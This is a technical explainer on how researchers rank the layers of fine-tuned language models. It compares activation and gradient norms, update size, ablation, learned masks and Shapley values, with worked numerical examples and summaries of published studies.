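# Activation and gradient magnitudes as measures of layer importance in fine-tuned language models

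## Background: layers, fine-tuning and two cheap measurements

A large language model is a stack of layers that all perform the same kind of computation, each with its own weights. Developers train the model on general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as summarising legal documents or writing code. Layer importance usually means a score that ranks the layers by how much they matter to that task. The two scores that need the least computation use quantities already computed when a model runs and trains. One is the size of the activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer while the model processes text. The other is the size of the gradients, the derivatives of the loss (the error that training reduces) with respect to the weights.

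An engineer with a fixed budget of trainable parameters has to decide which layers to put them in, a problem that Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) describe as a placement decision in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*. Current practice is to adapt every layer, according to Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, although training cost and response time are often reasons to adapt fewer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, Qwen3-8B has 36 and Llama-3.1-70B has 80. An interpretability researcher who wants to find where a learned behaviour sits, such as refusing certain requests, also has to decide which layers to examine first. The engineer and the researcher may need different rankings, because a layer that the model cannot do without is not necessarily one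 that fine-tuning changes much.

### Blocks and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector of a few thousand numbers. A layer, or block, takes in this sequence of vectors and returns a sequence of the same shape. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) divides the block into two sub-layers. Self-attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes proportions over the tokens in view and uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens. The feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately, with a simple non-linear function between two matrix multiplications. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the fine-tuning method of that name, counts four weight matrices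 in the attention sub-layer and two in the feed-forward network. "Layer" here means the whole block, except where a study scores single matrices.

Neither sub-layer replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it. If hₗ is the vector after block l, and fₗ stands for everything that block l computes, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁),

and, for a model of n blocks,

hₗ at the top = hₙ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + … + fₙ(hₙ₋₁).

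The running sum h is the residual stream. Through attention, fₗ also depends on the vectors of other tokens, which the notation leaves out. Because the stream has the same width everywhere, an experimenter can bypass block l by dropping the term fₗ, and the next block can still process the vector it receives. A layer has at least two activation norms, the length of hₗ, which reflects everything the first l blocks have added, and the length of fₗ(hₗ₋₁), which reflects what block l adds by itself.

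Normalisation complicates the picture a little. In most recent models each sub-layer works on a rescaled copy of the stream. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction and the shift:

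RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √(mean of the xᵢ²).

Here g is the learned scale and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. When the entries of x have mean zero, the two methods differ only in the learned shift. Multiplying the input by a positive constant doesn't change the output of either method. For example, with g set to one, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) and (30, 40) into the same vector, roughly (0.85, 1.13). According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm.

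The position of the normalisation step matters as well as its formula. The original transformer normalised the residual stream after each addition, which reset the stream's length. Xiong and colleagues call this Post-LN and contrast it with Pre-LN, which normalises only the copy that enters each sub-layer and adds one last normalisation before the prediction. In a Pre-LN model, nothing resets the stream between blocks, so its length can grow with depth. The first matrices of every sub-layer still receive inputs of a standard length, about the square root of the vector's width before the learned scale is applied.

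### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. It changes the pretrained weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so every new task would require another 175 billion.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each pretrained matrix W frozen and trains a small addition to it. The adapted matrix is

W + sBA,

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the inner dimension r, the rank, is small. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers; LoRA with r = 8 trains 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. The factor s is a constant that the engineer sets, and *AILoRA* (2025) gives the common choice α/r. Training starts with random entries in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. After training, as *BaLoRA*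 (2026) explains, the engineer can add the product into W once and for all, which leaves no extra computation at run time. Hu and colleagues cut the stored weights for one GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only the query and value matrices at rank 4. They also point out that LoRA can go on any subset of the weight matrices, and this freedom is what turns layer importance into a practical question.

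How well LoRA stands in for full fine-tuning depends on whether one compares performance or weights. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing experiments by Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reports their finding that well-configured LoRA can match the performance of full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights and finds that the two methods produce matrices with very different singular value decompositions, which break a matrix down into its separate directions of stretching. Two models can do a task equally well after different changes to their weights, so a measurement made on LoRA updates needs its own check before anyone applies it to full fine-tuning.

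### Norms and rank correlation

The Euclidean norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries: ‖(3, 4)‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the Euclidean norm of all its entries taken as one long vector. Abbes and colleagues use it to measure the size of the update that fine-tuning makes to a layer. Papers sometimes write ‖M‖₂ for the spectral norm of a matrix M, which is the largest factor by which M can stretch any vector. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm and is usually smaller.

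Scores from different measures come in different units, so researchers tend to compare the rankings. The Spearman correlation is the tool for this. Suppose that two invented measures, P and Q, score a model of four layers, and that rank 1 goes to the highest score:

| Layer | Score P | Rank by P | Score Q | Rank by Q | Squared difference of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
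| 2 | 12 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 90 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 14. For n layers without ties the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)),

which here gives 1 − 84/60 = −0.4, a mild disagreement. Identical rankings give +1 and reversed rankings −1. The formula is a shortcut for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the two columns of ranks. Where layers tie, researchers give each the average of the ranks that they share and compute the Pearson correlation directly.

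ρ depends only on the order of the scores, so if layer 4 scored 9,000 on P instead of 90, ρ would still be −0.4. Strong correlations are more likely to arise by chance when there are few layers. For example, two unrelated rankings of four layers agree perfectly one time in 24. For 36 layers, the correlation between two random orderings has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√35, or about 0.17. This probably understates the spread for unrelated scores in real models, because many scores rise or fall smoothly with depth, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated.

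Abbes and colleagues tested whether LoRA can stand in for full fine-tuning when ranking layers by update size. They ranked the layers of 13 model checkpoints after LoRA and again after full fine-tuning, and the two rankings correlated positively on every checkpoint. LoRA therefore preserves the order of the layers at least in part, even though the detailed structure of the updates differs.

### The gradient of a weight matrix

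Activation norms and gradient norms have a simple algebraic connection. For one weight matrix W and one token with input vector x, the output is y = Wx. The loss L depends on W only through y, and the derivative of L with respect to y is called the backward signal, δ. Training software computes δ by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the loss and working down.

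Entry i of the output is yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + …, so a small change in the single weight Wᵢⱼ alters yᵢ at the rate xⱼ and alters no other output. The derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is δᵢxⱼ. Collecting these products into a matrix gives the outer product of the two vectors,

∇L = δxᵀ (the gradient with respect to W).

Its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of δᵢ²xⱼ² over all i and j. That double sum splits into the sum of the δᵢ² times the sum of the xⱼ², and therefore

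‖∇L‖ = ‖δ‖ · ‖x‖.

If x = (3, 4) and δ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.2), their lengths are 5 and 0.3. The gradient matrix has rows (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8), and its Frobenius norm is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The gradient for a single token is an outer product, which has only one nonzero singular value, so its spectral norm is also 1.5.

*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) uses the identity to compute the gradient norm for each example with little extra work. Ordinary training software adds up the gradients of all the examples in a batch, so the individual norms are not available. Goodfellow's method finds each norm by multiplying the lengths of two vectors that backpropagation already computes. In a network whose layers have width p, the extra work per layer and example grows with p, while the work of backpropagation grows with p².

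The x in the identity is the input to the particular matrix. In a Pre-LN model, this is the normalised copy of the residual stream for the query, key and value matrices, and the output of the non-linear function for the second feed-forward matrix, so x is usually not the residual stream itself. For LoRA, where y = Wx + sBAx, the same reasoning gives a gradient of sδ(Ax)ᵀ with respect to B and s(Bᵀδ)xᵀ with respect to A. Since B starts at zero, the gradient of A is exactly zero at the first step, and a LoRA gradient norm measured then describes only B.

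Real inputs contain many tokens, and the same W acts on each of them. The gradient for a whole sequence is then the sum of the outer products δₜxₜᵀ over the token positions t. As *Sven* (2026) notes, this sum no longer factorises. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) gives the extended form, in which every pair of positions contributes a term:

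‖∇L‖² = Σₜ Σᵤ (δₜ · δᵤ)(xₜ · xᵤ).

The terms with t = u are the squared single-token norms, which cannot be negative, but the other terms can be. Suppose that 100 tokens each have a gradient of norm 1. If all the gradients point the same way, the sum has norm 100; if they are all at right angles to one another, it has norm 10; and if half of them point exactly opposite to the other half, it has norm 0. A sequence can therefore have a small gradient even when every token has a large one. The pairwise form also loses much of Goodfellow's computational saving, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length. For 4,096 tokens and a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the table of pairs is as large as the gradient that the method was meant to avoid forming.

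Gradients can also cancel between examples, and whether this affects the score depends on the order of operations. Abbes and colleagues take the norm of each example's gradient and then average the norms. Averaging the gradients before taking the norm gives an equal or smaller number. For two examples with equal and opposite gradients, it gives zero, while averaging the norms gives a positive score.

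### What each measurement costs

Measuring activation norms takes one forward pass, the computation that turns an input text into a prediction. The software records the length of the chosen vector at every layer during that pass, so a single run over the sample texts gives every layer a score.

Measuring gradient norms takes a backward pass as well as a forward pass. For each weight matrix, the forward pass computes one product, Wx, and the backward pass computes two: Wᵀδ, which carries the signal to the layer below, and δxᵀ, the gradient itself. Together, the two passes take roughly three times the arithmetic of a forward pass alone, and the software must keep the inputs x in memory until the backward pass reaches them. Freezing the weights removes only part of this work and memory use. Raschka, who writes about language model engineering, points out that backpropagation must still pass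 through the frozen network to reach adapters in early layers. It can stop sooner if the adapters are in the last few layers, which is one reason Xu and colleagues treat an adapter's depth as a separate factor in the resources training needs.

Ablation means removing a component to see what changes, and each removal requires another evaluation. Bypassing each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers in turn takes 37 evaluations, including one of the intact model. Testing every combination of layers would take far more, because 36 layers have about 69 billion subsets. Shapley values average a layer's effect over all the orders in which the layers could be added, and calculating them exactly by brute force would require evaluating every subset. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders. For 36 layers, 100 random orders take about 3,500 evaluations, each over the full set of test examples. These counts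 assume that the model is already trained. An engineer who wants to know how well adapters work in different sets of layers has to repeat the fine-tuning for each set.

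## What "importance" of a layer can mean

Researchers use "layer importance" to mean at least four quantities, which can rank the same layers differently. To define them, let θ₀ be the pretrained weights, Δ the change fine-tuning makes to all of them, Δₗ the part of that change in layer l, and L the loss on the task.

| Quantity | Formula | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | L(θ₀ with layer l bypassed) − L(θ₀) | Which layers to prune |
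| Plasticity | ‖Δₗ‖ | How to describe where fine-tuning changed the model |
| Update contribution | L(θ₀ + Δ − Δₗ) − L(θ₀ + Δ) | Where to look for the source of a fine-tuned behaviour |
| Placement benefit | L(θ₀) − L(θ₀ + Δˢ), where Δˢ is the change from training only the layers in a set S | Where to put adapters |

The formulas for necessity and plasticity come from Abbes and colleagues, who measure necessity on the pretrained model. Engineers who prune a model, deleting whole layers to make it smaller and faster, look for the blocks whose removal raises the loss least. The necessity score covers everything a block computes, most of which the block learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning may not change a necessary block much.

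The formula for plasticity doesn't include the loss, so a large value can reflect a useful, useless or harmful change. Abbes and colleagues also acknowledge that plasticity depends on the training procedure and isn't a fixed property of the layer. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) comes closer to connecting plasticity with performance by correlating the size of the weight change at each depth with the gain in accuracy over a large set of fine-tuned models. It finds a robust correlation about 60% of the way up the network. But this compares different models at the same depth, so it doesn't show that the layers that changed most within one model contributed most to performance on the task.

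To measure a layer's update contribution, the experimenter keeps the pretrained layer and removes only its fine-tuning update. The result depends on which other updates are still present. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.0, and either of two layers' updates would achieve this alone. Removing either one leaves the loss at 1.0, so both score zero, even though removing both would raise it back to 2.0.

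*Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) reports something close to this in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The experiments fine-tune the last six blocks of CLIP's image network on tasks such as recognising flowers and aircraft. In one result, reverting a subset of the updates, labelled VO, left accuracy unchanged, but keeping only the VO updates and restoring all other weights to their pretrained values recovered 0.808 of the improvement. A researcher who ran only the removal test would have concluded that the VO updates did nothing. Shapley values address this problem by averaging a layer's contribution over many combinations of layers.

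In the formula for placement benefit, the change Δˢ usually differs from the part of Δ that falls in S, because layers trained without the others may have to make up for them. Abbes and colleagues test a ranking by training adapters in only the top sixth of the layers, and then in only the bottom sixth. When they ranked the layers of Llama-3.1-8B by plasticity, average accuracy on multiple-choice tasks was 0.471 with adapters in the most plastic layers and 0.549 with adapters in the least plastic. On Qwen3-14B the difference was much smaller and went the other way, with 0.544 for the most plastic layers and 0.538 for the least. So the layers that change most when all of them can change are not always the best ones to train alone.

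Published methods often measure one of these quantities to make a decision that depends on another. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) stores one group of layers at low numerical precision, measures how far performance falls, and fine-tunes the group that causes the largest fall. The fall is a mild form of necessity, and the method uses it to choose which layers to train. *ADEPT* (2025), a continued pretraining method that adds layers to a model, does nearly the opposite. Its importance scores are generally highest in the lower layers, so it expands the deep ones. A necessity score alone can't determine whether to train a layer. High necessity can be a reason to train it, because the task relies on it, or a reason to leave it alone, because changes there may damage what the model already does.

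### Slope, distance and jump

Abbes and colleagues explain geometrically why the scores disagree. In a landscape where the weights are the coordinates and the loss is the height, the gradient is the slope at the pretrained weights. Plasticity is the straight-line distance from the pretrained weights to the final ones, and ablation is a jump to a distant point where the layer contributes nothing. The slope at the pretrained weights does not determine how far training will move them or how high the loss is at the ablated point.

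A second-order Taylor expansion gives the relations between them. Take the weights θ of one layer and hold the other layers fixed. Let g be the gradient and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how quickly the slope changes. For a small change u in the weights,

L(θ + u) ≈ L(θ) + g·u + ½uᵀHu.

Training looks for the u that makes this as low as possible. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the minimum is where the derivative g + Hu equals zero, and so

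u ≈ −H⁻¹g (the update).

Plasticity is then approximately ‖H⁻¹g‖, which lies between ‖g‖ divided by the largest curvature and ‖g‖ divided by the smallest. Of two layers with equal gradients, the more sharply curved one has the smaller update because its minimum is closer. For LoRA, which can move the weights only in some directions, Abbes and colleagues use the part of g that lies in those directions. Substituting u into the expansion gives a loss reduction of ½gᵀH⁻¹g, which is the placement benefit of training this layer alone.

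Ablation uses the same expansion with u = −θ, which sets the layer's weights to zero:

L(0) − L(θ) ≈ −g·θ + ½θᵀHθ (the cost of ablation).

Higher curvature makes a layer's update smaller and the damage from ablating it larger. Removing a layer with high curvature and large weights does a lot of damage, but the layer changes little during training. If such layers sit at one end of the network and low-curvature layers at the other, ranking layers by ablation damage will tend to give the opposite order to ranking them by update size. Abbes and colleagues did find necessity and plasticity opposed in transformers of up to 14 billion parameters. The ablation formula is less reliable than the update formula because a Taylor expansion is accurate only near its starting point, and setting a whole layer to zero is a large change. Abbes and colleagues point out that the higher-order terms the formula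 omits are not negligible.

The rankings coincide only under special conditions. Abbes and colleagues name two, an exactly quadratic loss with the same curvature in every direction within each layer, or an ablation so small that only the slope matters. Neither guarantees agreement. If the loss is quadratic and every layer has the same curvature c in all directions, which is stricter than their first condition, the update has size ‖g‖/c and reduces the loss by ‖g‖²/(2c), so gradient norm, plasticity and placement benefit all give the same ranking. But ablation increases the loss by −g·θ + ½c‖θ‖², which also depends on the size of the weights and the angle between g and θ. If both are the same in every layer, the ablation ranking matches the gradient ranking when the angle is obtuse and reverses it when the angle is acute. A tiny ablation, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction ε, increases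 the loss by about −εg·θ, which depends on the same two things.

### An example with two layers

In a simple example, a model has two layers with one weight each. Each layer adds ½H(θ − θ*)² to the loss, where θ is the layer's weight and θ* is the best value of that weight for the new task. Layer 1 has H = 10, θ = 1 and θ* = 1.1. Layer 2 has H = 1, θ = 1 and θ* = 1.5. Setting θ to zero represents removing the layer.

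| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 1.0 | 0.5 | Layer 1 |
| Necessity (cost of ablation) | 6.0 | 1.0 | Layer 1 |
| Plasticity (size of update) | 0.1 | 0.5 | Layer 2 |
| Update contribution | 0.05 | 0.125 | Layer 2 |
| Placement benefit | 0.05 | 0.125 | Layer 2 |

For layer 1, the gradient is 10 × (1 − 1.1) = −1. Training moves the weight by 0.1 and eliminates a loss of ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05. Removing the layer raises its share of the loss from 0.05 to ½ × 10 × 1.1² = 6.05, an increase of 6.0. The expansion gives the same increase, −g·θ + ½Hθ² = 1 + 5 = 6, because the loss is exactly quadratic.

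An engineer who could train only one layer and chose it by gradient size would pick layer 1 and get 40% of the loss reduction available from layer 2. The loss curves more sharply in layer 1, so the gradient is large there even though the weight is already close to its best value. Each layer's loss is quadratic with a single curvature, so the example meets the first of the two conditions above, but the rankings still disagree because the two layers have different curvatures.

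*Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (2025) argues for choosing layers by gradient norm, because high norms suggest large weight updates that reduce the loss rapidly and may also carry more information about the task. In the example, the argument about speed is correct for the first few steps. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, a single step takes layer 1 to its best value and reduces the loss by 0.05, while the same step in layer 2 reduces it by only 0.024. After three steps, layer 2 has reduced the loss by 0.059, and its contribution continues to grow towards 0.125. At least in this simple case, the initial gradient is a better guide to a very short training run than to a complete one.

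Update contribution equals placement benefit in the table only because the two layers do not interact. When they do interact, and training has reached the joint minimum of a quadratic loss, the gradient there is zero and the cost of removing one layer's update is

½ΔₗᵀHΔₗ.

Under this formula, a large update can matter less than a small one. Removing an update of size 1 from a layer with curvature 0.05 raises the loss by 0.025, while removing an update of size 0.2 from a layer with curvature 10 raises it by 0.2, eight times as much.

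### Removing updates from a trained model

*FRAMES2LORA* (Suri, Baskar and Manocha, 2026) compares the size of updates with their effect in SmolVLM2, a 2.2-billion-parameter vision-language model. The method converts a video into a LoRA adapter so that the model can answer questions about the video without receiving any frames. A separate network, the hypernetwork, generates the adapter in one forward pass. The adapter has rank 16 and changes only the last feed-forward matrix in each layer.

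To test a layer, Suri and colleagues set its update to zero, left the rest of the adapter in place, and recorded the change in the log-probability of a reference caption, averaged over the caption's tokens. Some early layers had relatively large updates by Frobenius norm, but removing those updates barely changed the score. Removing the update from any one of several later layers lowered the score more. They conclude that the norm alone is not a complete measure of an update's importance.

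They also measured how far the adapter shifts the residual stream towards the words of the reference caption. The shift pointed only weakly in that direction in the early and middle layers, and much more strongly in the later ones. This is weaker evidence than the removal test, because an early update can help by changing what later layers compute, even if it doesn't point towards the output words itself.

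It is uncertain how far the removal result applies to ordinary fine-tuning. The hypernetwork predicts each adapter from the video, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains the adapter directly over many gradient steps, and the two may distribute changes differently across the layers. Removing one layer at a time could also underestimate the importance of early-layer updates that can replace one another.

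A different experiment showed that the same adapters do contain parts that can replace one another. A rank-16 adapter is the sum of 16 slices, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. Suri and colleagues scored each slice by multiplying the norms of its two factors, then tested different subsets of slices on 500 video-captioning examples. They measured performance with token F1, which reflects how many words a caption shares with the reference.

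| Slices kept | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.056 |
| Smallest only | 0.056 |
| Largest only | 0.089 |
| Four largest | 0.120 |
| All 16 | 0.126 |
| All except the largest | 0.132 |

The norm is a useful guide to which slices to keep, since the largest slice alone gives nearly half of the adapter's improvement and the smallest gives none. But removing the largest slice did no detectable harm, as the score rose slightly, within the margin of error. Keeping only one component and removing it suggested opposite conclusions about its importance, as they did for the VO updates in CLIP.

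Evidence from language models doesn't support a general rule that late updates matter most. *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential* (2025) proposes improving performance by removing all LoRA updates above a "boundary layer" after training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method tries 32 boundaries on validation examples, keeps the best, and evaluates it on a separate test set. Where this helps, the upper layers' updates together reduce performance. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), weight change peaked in the final layer, but exchanging groups of layers between the base and fine-tuned models changed performance only slightly. Both methods affect several layers at once, so their results are not directly comparable with those of single-layer removals.

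### Learning a mask over the updates

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, score all the updates together instead of removing them one by one. Their method, ILA, is for alignment, meaning training a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Each "layer" in ILA is a single weight matrix. Llama 2-7B has 225 such layers, seven in each of its 32 blocks plus the output matrix.

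ILA begins by fine-tuning every matrix, usually with LoRA, until the loss is stable. It then freezes the pretrained weights and the updates, and gives each update a multiplier between 0 and 1:

adapted matrix i = Wᵢ + σ(qᵢ) · sBᵢAᵢ.

Here qᵢ is the importance score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to lower the loss, and matrices that end with higher scores count as more important. This second stage uses 128 batches of data and takes about 11 minutes.

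Shi and colleagues define the ideal mask as the one that gives the lowest loss while keeping only a limited number of updates. The problem that ILA solves in practice leaves out the limit, so nothing pushes the multiplier of a useless but harmless update towards zero. By the chain rule, each score changes according to

∂L/∂qᵢ = σ′(qᵢ) · (Gᵢ · sBᵢAᵢ),

where Gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the adapted matrix and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. This derivative gives the effect of making the update slightly stronger or weaker. With a starting score of 4, one of three that they tried, every multiplier begins at 0.98, and the derivatives describe a model very close to the fully fine-tuned one. ILA is therefore nearest to update contribution, although it follows a local slope where a removal test makes a jump. It does not measure necessity, because the pretrained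 matrix always stays in place. It differs from plasticity too, since a large update can have a low score if strengthening or weakening it hardly affects the loss.

The scores were very similar across three alignment datasets: LIMA (about 1,000 examples), No Robots (10,000) and Alpaca-GPT4 (52,000). Shi and colleagues took the top 75% of matrices from each dataset and calculated the Jaccard similarity, the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was between 0.89 and 0.93 for Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B. Two random sets of this size would have a similarity of about 0.60, so the agreement is clearly more than chance, but weaker than "90% overlap" suggests. In a model with 225 matrices, a similarity of 0.9 means that the two sets share about 160 of their 169 members, while random sets would share about 127.

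Other comparisons help to interpret the figure:

| Top-75% sets compared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Different alignment datasets, same model | 0.89–0.93 |
| Different random seeds, same dataset | 0.91–0.92 |
| Different starting scores, same dataset | 0.78–0.88 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning, same dataset | 0.80–0.86 |
| After 1% of training and at later stages | 0.69–0.70 |
| Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B | 0.66–0.75 |
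| Random sets (calculated) | about 0.60 |

Changing the dataset altered the selection about as little as changing the random seed, and less than changing the starting score, which is an arbitrary setting of the method. Shi and colleagues interpret this stability as a sign that models learn similar capabilities from different alignment datasets. It might also reflect properties of the pretrained model, or of ILA, that would persist for almost any task. They found a similarity of 0.86 between the selections for two reasoning datasets on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but those datasets are also of the same kind. Comparing an alignment dataset with a reasoning dataset on the same model would better test the two explanations.

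After 1% of training, the selection of layers was only a little closer to the final one than a random selection would be, which matters for anyone who hopes to choose layers before fine-tuning. By 25% of training, the similarity to the final selection had reached 0.91.

Shi and colleagues then used the scores to choose which matrices to fine-tune. They froze the lowest-scoring quarter and fine-tuned the rest from the start. Llama 2-7B fine-tuned this way on No Robots scored 4.15 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4o, compared with 3.98 for LoRA on every matrix. Freezing random matrices gave 3.96 and 3.89, and freezing the first ones in the network gave 3.71. Elsewhere the paper reports 4.33 and 4.02 for what appears to be the same comparison between ILA and ordinary LoRA, so the direction of the gain is more certain than its size.

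They also trained only the highest-scoring matrices of Mistral-7B. Training the top 30% gave 4.75 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 4.68 from training all the matrices, and training the top 10% gave 4.39. They give no result for a random 30%, so it is unclear how much the choice of matrices mattered, since LoRA may not need all of them.

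## Shapley values and related ways of dividing credit among layers

Shapley values can give credit to interchangeable parts, such as the VO updates in CLIP. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of how a group of players can divide what they earn together. Here the players are layers, and a value function v(S) gives the model's performance on a task when only the layers in the set S are active. A layer l's marginal contribution to S is the gain from adding it to that set, v(S ∪ {l}) − v(S).

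Suppose an experimenter activates the n layers one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value φₗ is layer l's marginal contribution averaged over all n! possible orders. Grouping the orders in which the same set S comes before layer l gives the usual formula:

φₗ = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {l}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S of layers that excludes l, and |S| is the number of layers in S. The layers before l can be ordered in |S|! ways and the layers after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so w(S) is the proportion of all orders in which the layers in S, and no others, come before l.

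Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. Efficiency requires the values to add up to v(all layers) − v(no layers). Symmetry requires two layers that add the same amount to every set to receive the same value. The null-player condition gives zero to a layer that adds nothing to any set. Additivity requires that, if performance is the sum of the scores on two tasks, a layer's value is the sum of its values on the two tasks. These are conditions for dividing credit fairly, and they don't guarantee that the layer with the lowest value is the best one to prune or that the layer with the highest value is the best one to train.

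### Three layers, two of them interchangeable

Suppose that layers A and B can do the same job. Either one raises performance from 0 to 6, and having both adds nothing more. Layer C is useless by itself but adds 4 when A or B is present. So v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 6, v(C) = 0, and v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 10. The six possible orders give these marginal contributions:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
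|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 |

Removing one layer from the complete model gives the opposite ranking. Performance stays at 10 without A or without B and falls to 6 without C, so ablation scores A and B at 0 and C at 4. Ablation measures only what a layer adds when it comes last, and by then B is always present to substitute for A. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which A comes before B, where A adds 7.33 on average. If the layers did not interact, every row of the table would be the same and the two methods would agree. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), which uses Shapley values to compress language models, makes the same point about compression errors that add up.

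The ablation ranking is the better guide here for deleting one layer, because deleting A or B doesn't reduce performance, while deleting C, the layer with the lowest Shapley value, reduces it by 4. The Shapley ranking is better for deleting two layers. Following it means deleting C and then A or B, which leaves a performance of 6, the best possible with one layer. Following the ablation ranking means deleting both A and B, which leaves a performance of 0. Repeating the ablation after each deletion leads to the best choice in both cases, because once A is gone, deleting B would reduce performance by 10 instead of 0.

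### Estimating the values

To estimate Shapley values, researchers draw a random order of the layers, add or remove them one by one, and record each change in performance. They then average each layer's changes over many orders. In each order the changes add up to v(all layers) − v(no layers), so the estimates satisfy efficiency however few orders researchers draw.

The ranking is less certain. In the example, A's contribution exceeds C's by 1 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 4.7 across orders. The standard error is 0.95 after 25 orders, about as large as the difference, and 0.47 after 100.

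In 1972, Guillermo Owen described another way to calculate the same values. Each layer is assigned a random arrival time between 0 and 1. When a layer arrives at time p, each other layer is already present with probability p. The layer's Shapley value is its expected contribution to the set of layers already present, averaged over all p from 0 to 1. Layer C adds 4 unless A and B are both absent, so its expected contribution at p is 4 × (1 − (1 − p)²), which averages 2.67, as before.

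### Removing layers or reverting their updates

For a fine-tuned model, "a layer is absent" can mean two different things, and each gives a different game.

| | Removing whole layers | Reverting updates |
|---|---|---|
| State of an absent layer | Bypassed | Back to its pretrained weights |
| Model with every layer absent | Token vectors go straight to the output | The pretrained model |
| What the values add up to | Everything the layers contribute | The improvement from fine-tuning |
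| Single-layer counterpart | Necessity | Update contribution |

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) published an early study of the removal game, *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*. They treated each attention and feed-forward sub-layer as a separate player. Llama 3 8B has 64 sub-layers, which form about 18 billion billion subsets. They needed only about 250 of these subsets because they removed only neighbouring sub-layers, and never more than four. They reasoned that distant layers interact weakly and that a model with many layers missing already performs at chance, so removing one more changes little.

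Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral-8x7B on six sets of questions about reading, science and common sense. In Llama 3 8B, the three highest-scoring sub-layers received 29% of the total value, compared with about 5% under an equal division. In the two larger models, the top three received about 37%. Most of the top sub-layers, which they called cornerstone layers, were in the first block or two. They then checked the scores by removing one sub-layer at a time. In Llama 3 8B, removing a cornerstone layer lowered performance by 29.3% on average, often to the level of guessing, while removing any other sub-layer lowered it by 1.6%.

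The first few layers are almost certainly important, which complicates any study that correlates necessity with something else. For this reason, Abbes and colleagues recompute their correlations without the first layer. But the agreement between the Shapley values and the ablation test provides less support than it seems to, because the sampling scheme makes the two similar. In the three-layer example, never removing more than one layer would give scores of 0, 0 and 4, the same as the ablation scores. If two interchangeable sub-layers are far apart, the scheme never removes both at once, so both score low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may introduce bias.

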